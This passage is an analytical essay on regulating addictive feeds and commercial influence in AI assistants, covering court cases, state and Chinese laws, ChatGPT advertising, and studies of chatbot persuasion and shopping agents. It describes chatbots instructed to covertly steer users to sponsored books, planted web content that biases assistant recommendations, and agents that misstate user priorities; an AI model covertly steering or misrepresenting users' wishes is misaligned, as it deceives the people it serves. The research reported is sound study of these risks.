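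The medical objection to calling feeds "addictive" is largely fair. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. The word also suggests a comparison with heroin that the evidence doesn't support for most users.

A law can reduce a harm that isn't a disease. People can lose sleep every night without having a disorder, and speed limits don't depend on drivers having one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define an addictive feature as one that people would turn down if they could choose in advance, which also avoids the question of whether those people have a disorder. Researchers can measure this by offering people limits on their use and counting how many accept.

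By this definition, a thriller could be addictive for a reader who had planned to sleep, so ITIF is right that the category reaches beyond apps. But a book ends and doesn't change in response to the reader, whereas a feed can learn what keeps a particular person awake and supply more of it. Television is a harder case, because a streaming service's autoplay works much like a social network's. The DFA would cover both, which seems consistent rather than absurd.

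ITIF's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because "excessive" use has to be judged against some standard, and neither one hour a day nor five is excessive for everyone. A regulator could compare how much people watch with how much they planned to watch, but a company would then need to ask them about their plans, and the proposals don't clearly require that.

### American juries

In the United States, individual users and state governments have taken the companies to court. The first trial over harm to a young user ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their services. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for her compulsive use and her depression. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation,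 most of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

The companies disputed the verdict. Meta had argued that her difficulties came from her life at home. The jury had to decide what caused one person's suffering, which the Commission does not need to do when it assesses risk across a whole population. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about the average user, but it may frighten companies facing thousands of similar claims more than a preliminary finding would.

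A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer law. That case mostly concerned sexual exploitation and misleading assurances about children's safety, so it has less to do with addictive feeds. TikTok has since reached a settlement in Alabama. European officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

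American plaintiffs focus on design partly because Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Separating design from content is somewhat artificial. Few people would stay up scrolling through dull videos, and the harm in a rabbit hole comes from the design and the videos together.

### State laws and the free-speech defence

New York and California passed laws on addictive feeds in 2024. Broadly, both laws define an addictive feed as one that uses information about the viewer or the viewer's device to select or rank user-generated posts. Platforms may not show such feeds to minors without a parent's consent. Feeds that show only posts from accounts the viewer follows, in chronological order, are generally exempt.

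This definition is easy to apply because it doesn't require measuring compulsive use, but it fits the word "addictive" badly. It would cover a personalised selection of ten poems a day but not an endless chronological feed, even if a boy scrolled through the feed all night.

New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law in court, arguing that ranking posts is speech and that the state may not restrict it.

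The argument has support from the US Supreme Court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority compared platforms that choose and arrange posts by their own standards to newspaper editors, but it expressly did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave. A platform that demotes racist posts expresses a view about what belongs on its site, but it is much less clear what view it expresses when its software shows a girl whatever she is likely to watch longest.

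In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed rules as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. But it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges.

The free-speech defence also carries a risk for the companies. In 2024 another federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. A company that defends its ranking as speech to defeat a state law may find it harder to argue in a later lawsuit that its users are responsible for the content it recommends. The defence is even weaker for autoplay and midnight notifications, which express little opinion.

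### China's ban

China banned addictive recommendation models earlier and in broader terms. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have forbidden companies to set up models that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. Companies also may not use algorithms to induce internet addiction in minors, and they must let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags describing their interests.

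The Chinese rule covers overspending as well as addiction, which makes sense for recommender systems because the same software can keep people watching or buying. The shop that offered candles to customers in a low mood could fall under this rule even if it didn't cause the significant harm that the EU's AI Act requires.

But the rules define neither addiction nor excessive spending, and the usual fine is at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Officials can also take stronger measures, such as suspending a service's updates, and in late 2024 they began a campaign against algorithms that encourage overuse. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values. A vague ban lets any government choose its targets, which is more dangerous when that government also directs what people may read.

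### Addictive or manipulative

A design can be addictive without being manipulative. Imagine a puzzle app with no advertisements, notifications or streaks. Its designer offers an unlimited supply of good puzzles because she thinks people will enjoy solving them, and she tells users that many play longer than they planned. One man still plays until two in the morning several nights a week and wishes he didn't. The app is addictive for him by the economists' definition, but the designer hides nothing, causes no false beliefs and cares whether the puzzles are worth his time. She would begin to look like a manipulator if she learned when he was most tired and saved his favourite puzzles for that hour.

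The booking site that puts hotel C first for the commission is manipulative but not addictive. A traveller may use it once a year for ten minutes and have no trouble leaving, so a limit on scrolling or viewing time would not help her.

"Manipulative" describes how an influence works on someone, whereas "addictive" describes a pattern of use. The two overlap most when an influence works through weakness of will, which Noggle now counts as a form of manipulation. They also overlap when a feed learns to keep a viewer up late with sad videos and its managers know this but don't change it.

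Regulators therefore need both a duty to reduce risk and a ban on manipulation. The duty can protect people from a feed whose designers made an honest mistake, which the ban might not cover if it required intent. But a regulator who looked only for compulsive use would inspect the puzzle app and ignore the booking site.

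## AI assistants that recommend and buy

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude act as recommender systems when they pick a product for someone. A traveller on a booking site can scroll past one hotel to find others. If she asks a chatbot where to stay, it may name one hotel and give her a paragraph of reasons, and she may never learn what else was available.

An AI assistant tailors its reasons for a recommendation to the individual user. If she has mentioned that she sleeps badly, it can point out that hotel C has thick walls. That may be true, but hotel A's walls may be thicker. Advertising is also easier to hide in a paragraph than in a list, where each paid entry can carry its own label. And if the assistant books the room, she skips the step where she would have checked the price herself.

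The same features could make an assistant a far better adviser than a feed. It can ask her what she wants instead of guessing from her clicks, read hundreds of reviews, and compare several booking sites regardless of the commission each hotel pays. Whether she gets this help depends partly on how the assistant's owner makes money.

### Advertising beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They are shown to adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, though people on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), every advertisement is labelled "sponsored", appears separately from the answer and has no influence on it. The company chooses advertisements based on the conversation's topic and may also use past chats. It keeps advertisements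 away from subjects such as health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks.

The software's design fits that promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the answer and another that selects the advertisement. The second system includes a language model that reads the chat and nominates advertisements.

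OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). There, OpenAI also promised businesses "more native ways" to deal with users. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and 1.2 billion weekly users.

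Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. Spread over today's users, that would be about $83 each a year, compared with roughly $1 at the August rate. OpenAI can reach part of that goal by adding users and showing more advertisements, but it will also have a strong reason to make each advertisement more effective.

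Commercial pressure can make advertising labels less noticeable. The Pixel Envy post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the coloured background behind Google's search advertisements gradually turned white, and criticises ChatGPT's advertisements for having only a grey background and the word "Sponsored". NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't let advertising affect answers, but outsiders can't easily check, because an answer that favours a paying hotel may look just like an honest one.

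OpenAI is also testing advertisements that users can click to chat with a "Sponsored Agent" that speaks for the business, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In the Korean news article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, 최 (2026) reports that these chats are labeled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Like a salesperson in a shop, a sponsored agent can be useful to customers who know whom it works for. They may find that harder to remember when it uses the same chat window as their usual assistant.

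Other companies have made different choices. The table gives their published positions as of May 2026, collected by Qiu and Mei (2026) in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

| Assistant | Paid advertising | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers | Free and Go plans only |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers | Microsoft uses the whole conversation to choose advertisements, and a line of text explains the connection |
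| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summary | Google's existing advertising auctions supply them |
| Meta AI | None disclosed inside chats | Meta may use chats to personalise advertisements in its other apps |
| Perplexity | None in product listings | Users can buy products without leaving Perplexity |
| Claude | None | Anthropic also rules out product placements that users didn't ask for |

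### Commissions and refusals

The company that makes an assistant can also earn money from the sale itself. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it let Americans buy some products inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a small fee for each purchase. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT recommended. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI's reason was that buying this way is more convenient, which is plausible, but those were also the only shops that paid it a fee. OpenAI has since moved towards sending buyers to the shops' own checkouts.

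*Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 post by Anthropic, explains why the company refuses to carry advertising. It argues that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search box, often about personal matters. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant without advertisers can explore causes such as stress, while one with advertisers has an incentive to look for something to sell. The post adds that even advertisements kept clearly separate from the assistant's answers would reward the company for keeping people talking, when the most useful conversation may be short.

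That last argument applies to every advertisement on ChatGPT, however well OpenAI labels it, and the problem is the same one that pursuing engagement causes in feeds. But Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so refusing advertisements costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic also has not ruled out changing its policy, and promised to explain its reasons if it does.

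Perplexity, an AI search company, tried selling sponsored follow-up questions before it moved away from advertising. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that ads could make users doubt everything they read on Perplexity.

### From product mentions to preferences

Qiu and Mei expect commercial influence to spread well beyond labelled boxes. They measure it by comparing two probabilities:

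influence = chance of choosing the product with the intervention − chance without it

The intervention can come from an advertiser, from a company favouring its own products, or from an outsider who plants material for the assistant to find. Qiu and Mei sort its effects into four levels:

- **Product mention:** the assistant names a particular product.
- **Framing:** it presents a whole category or point of view favourably. A question about tiredness might lead to advice about vitamins instead of sleep.
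- **Redirection:** it guides the user's next step, for example by choosing which travel site to search.
- **Preference shaping:** it changes what the user wants over many conversations.

An assistant can help sell a product without naming it, by framing its answers to favor that kind of product. Suppose people ask an assistant how to get fit, and it recommends a treadmill in 20% of its answers. One manufacturer dominates the market, so 40% of the people who get that advice buy its treadmill, which is 8% of everyone who asked (0.2 × 0.4). If the manufacturer pays to have treadmills recommended in half of all answers, that figure rises to 20% (0.5 × 0.4). The payment has raised the share of people who buy its treadmill by 12 percentage points, but no sentence in any answer is an obvious place for a label disclosing it.

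Redirection can be even harder to see. If an assistant searches only one travel site and hotel A isn't listed there, the traveller can't find it by scrolling through the results. Qiu and Mei point out that an early choice like this limits everything that follows.

To judge any of these influences, somebody has to show that it occurred, estimate what would have happened without it, and give users a way to resist or reverse it. All three tasks are harder for influences later in the list. A user can ignore a named product more easily than she can discount a framing she hasn't noticed.

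Qiu and Mei rightly call the evidence for the deeper levels "fragmentary". They cite experiments in which website owners made their pages up to about 40% more visible in AI answers by adding material such as quotations and statistics. In others, manipulated web pages made a camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended. These tricks also work on assistants that carry no advertising. Other studies have found that language models and biased writing assistants can shift people's political opinions. These experiments show that such influence is possible, but not that any company sells it, and there is very little direct evidence that assistants shape preferences for commercial reasons.

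The paper also argues that the deeper forms matter most for people's autonomy. That may be true, but the largest effects on purchases so far come from experiments at the shallowest level, where a chatbot only recommends a product.

### Whether people notice

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Brian Tang and colleagues tested whether people notice advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies, and compared versions with and without them in an experiment with 179 participants. According to Qiu and Mei, 49% of users did not notice the advertisements. Participants preferred answers with hidden advertisements to answers without any, but called the practice manipulative and intrusive once they knew about it.

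The advertisements could have been harmful even though participants liked the answers. A specific product can make an answer feel more helpful, and participants couldn't see the answers they would have received without the advertisements. Their later disapproval suggests that they would have rejected the method if someone had asked them first, though it doesn't prove that anyone bought something unsuitable.

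In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 people pick an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and the chatbot tried to persuade people to pick one of those.

| How people chose | Took a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored placements | 22% |
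| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61% |

People who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search page barely changed that rate, but the chatbot nearly tripled it. Most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and fewer than one in ten noticed when the researchers told it to hide this. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

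Labels worked less well here than in the earlier experiments with search advertisements, in which clear wording reduced clicks by about a quarter. The chatbot has just given people several good reasons to choose this book, and a label doesn't give them any reason to choose the others.

The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the 61% shows what a company could do if it chose to, not what ChatGPT does today. The choice of a free book is also easy to influence, because a poor one does little harm. People may well argue back more when choosing a mortgage.

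### Shopping in a hostile market

Even an assistant that works only for its user has to buy from shops, and many shops try to steer their customers. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well software agents cope with this steering. They built nine imitation marketplaces, covering goods and services from groceries to holiday lodging, and gave agents 52 shopping tasks. A typical task might be to find a laptop under $1,000 that is as light as possible and has the longest battery life. Each marketplace had about 70 products for a given task, and exactly one met every requirement and was best on every preference.

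Each agent shopped in two versions of the same marketplace, one without steering and one with eight steering methods that real shops use. All eight methods favoured products other than the best one. The goods, facts and final prices were the same in both versions, and neither displayed anything false.

Across models from five families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it. Purchases of the six products the shop was promoting rose from 1.3% to 62.8%. Steering therefore sent most of the lost purchases where the shop wanted them, rather than just causing more mistakes. Purchases that missed the best product scored only about 0.11 out of 1 on a measure of how well they served the user's preferences, so the promoted products weren't close substitutes.

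Li and colleagues then tried each method alone on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most resistant of the five models, set to spend little effort on reasoning.

| Steering switched on | What the shop does | Best product bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | Puts labelled paid listings near the top | 63% |
| Preferential ranking | Lists favoured products first | 75% |
| Drip pricing | Reveals part of the price late | 83% |
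| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras or upgrades | 90% |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 93% |
| Friction | Adds steps to reach other products | 95% |
| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays ratings prominently | 97% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Displays "low stock" and similar notices | 98% |
| All eight | | 52% |

Notices about low stock had little effect on the agents, perhaps because software doesn't feel embarrassed or hurried. Position mattered much more, as it does for people. In the Expedia experiment, a higher place made travellers more likely to look at a hotel, but once they had looked, it didn't affect whether they booked. With the agents, position also affected what they bought after looking. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 out of 60 to all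 60, and the number that bought it rose from none to 48.

Agents often stopped searching once they found an acceptable option. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, agents usually favoured the one named first, and some said the user had wanted that priority. Others mistook a price shown early on for the full price.

More reasoning helped. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 90% of the time in the steered version of the general store. But in a larger store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model's success rate fell from 90% without steering to zero with it. In all 50 steered attempts, it stopped at the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements.

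A better procedure recovered much of the loss. The researchers had the agent write down the user's request before it started browsing, and gave it a tool for checking whether its search was complete and its facts were settled. In the large store, this raised the share of best purchases from zero to 80%. Written advice to do the same things raised it to only 13%. The procedure more than doubled the time the agent took in the smaller store, so a company that pays for the computing has a reason to skip it.

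CAVEAT doesn't measure how common steering is. Li and colleagues built the conflict of interest into every task by choosing the promoted products at random and always excluding the best one. On a real site, the top product is sometimes the best one. The benchmark also doesn't compare the agents with human shoppers. Few people would read through 88 pages of laptops, so an agent that does badly in these stores might still do better than its user would.

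### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, and in many countries a financial adviser must put the client's interests first. Lawyers call people with such duties fiduciaries. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, proposes a similar standard for software, under which an assistant is loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the ones that remain and put the user's interests first. The idea builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's argument that companies holding a lot of personal data should be "information fiduciaries".

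The main advantage of a duty of loyalty is that it changes what an authority has to prove. Consumer law usually requires the authority to show that a practice was likely to impair people's decisions. Under a strict duty of loyalty, a secret commission is itself a breach, so nobody needs to work out which hotel the traveller would otherwise have booked. This makes the duty well suited to AI assistants, because there is no record of the answer she would have received without the commission.

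ChatGPT's current advertisements might satisfy such a duty if OpenAI's description of them is accurate, because professional advisers may have some conflicts of interest as long as the client understands and accepts them. An assistant would violate the duty if it recommended a hotel because the hotel had secretly paid for the recommendation.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection to Balkin's proposal in a 2019 article. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, so a company whose income depends on exploiting users' attention and data can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. This problem is serious for businesses funded by advertising but less so for those funded by subscriptions, and law firms make a profit while owing duties to their clients. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract lawmakers from breaking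 up or restricting the largest companies.

A strict duty could also leave some people without help. Britain banned commissions for advice on retail investments at the end of 2012, which removed an obvious source of bias. But advisers then had to charge fees, which people with small savings were often unwilling to pay. If lawmakers banned advertising in assistants, companies might restrict their free versions. A ban only on payments that affect the recommendation would be less likely to have this effect, because companies could still sell labelled space beside it.

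It is also unclear what a loyal assistant should do when a user's wishes conflict with her interests. If she asks for the cheapest flight and it leaves at four in the morning, a good travel agent would mention the departure time and then book what she wanted. That rule is sensible for most purchases, but it doesn't help much when a compulsive gambler asks her assistant to place another bet.

The shopping agents in CAVEAT failed because they searched poorly. Nobody had paid them to choose badly, so a duty of loyalty wouldn't have prevented those failures. Human fiduciaries owe their clients reasonable care as well as loyalty, and an assistant that spends someone's money should probably owe both. Care would also be easier to test than loyalty, because an authority could send agents into imitation shops and count how often they bought the right thing.

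### Assistants under the Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would hold companies to a general standard of professional diligence, which is less demanding than a duty of loyalty because an honest trader may still pursue its own profit. The proposal would also let users turn off compulsive features, including in some interactions with AI, but this provision is aimed at chatbots that keep people talking and would do little about one that recommends the wrong hotel.

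Article 10, which bans interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, is more relevant to advice. A chat window is an online interface, so an authority could use the article against a company that slipped paid recommendations into its answers. The authority would still need evidence of the payment, and probably an experiment like Salvi and colleagues' to show the likely effect on consumers.

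Article 10 is harder to apply to a shop that steers somebody's agent. The article protects consumers, but here the consumer never sees the shop's pages. An authority could argue that the shop has still distorted her economic behaviour, since she pays for something she would not have chosen. The shop could answer that it displayed every fact correctly, and that she should complain to the company whose agent stopped at the first page. The law's "average consumer" is reasonably observant, and a court would have to decide whether to hold her software to the same standard.
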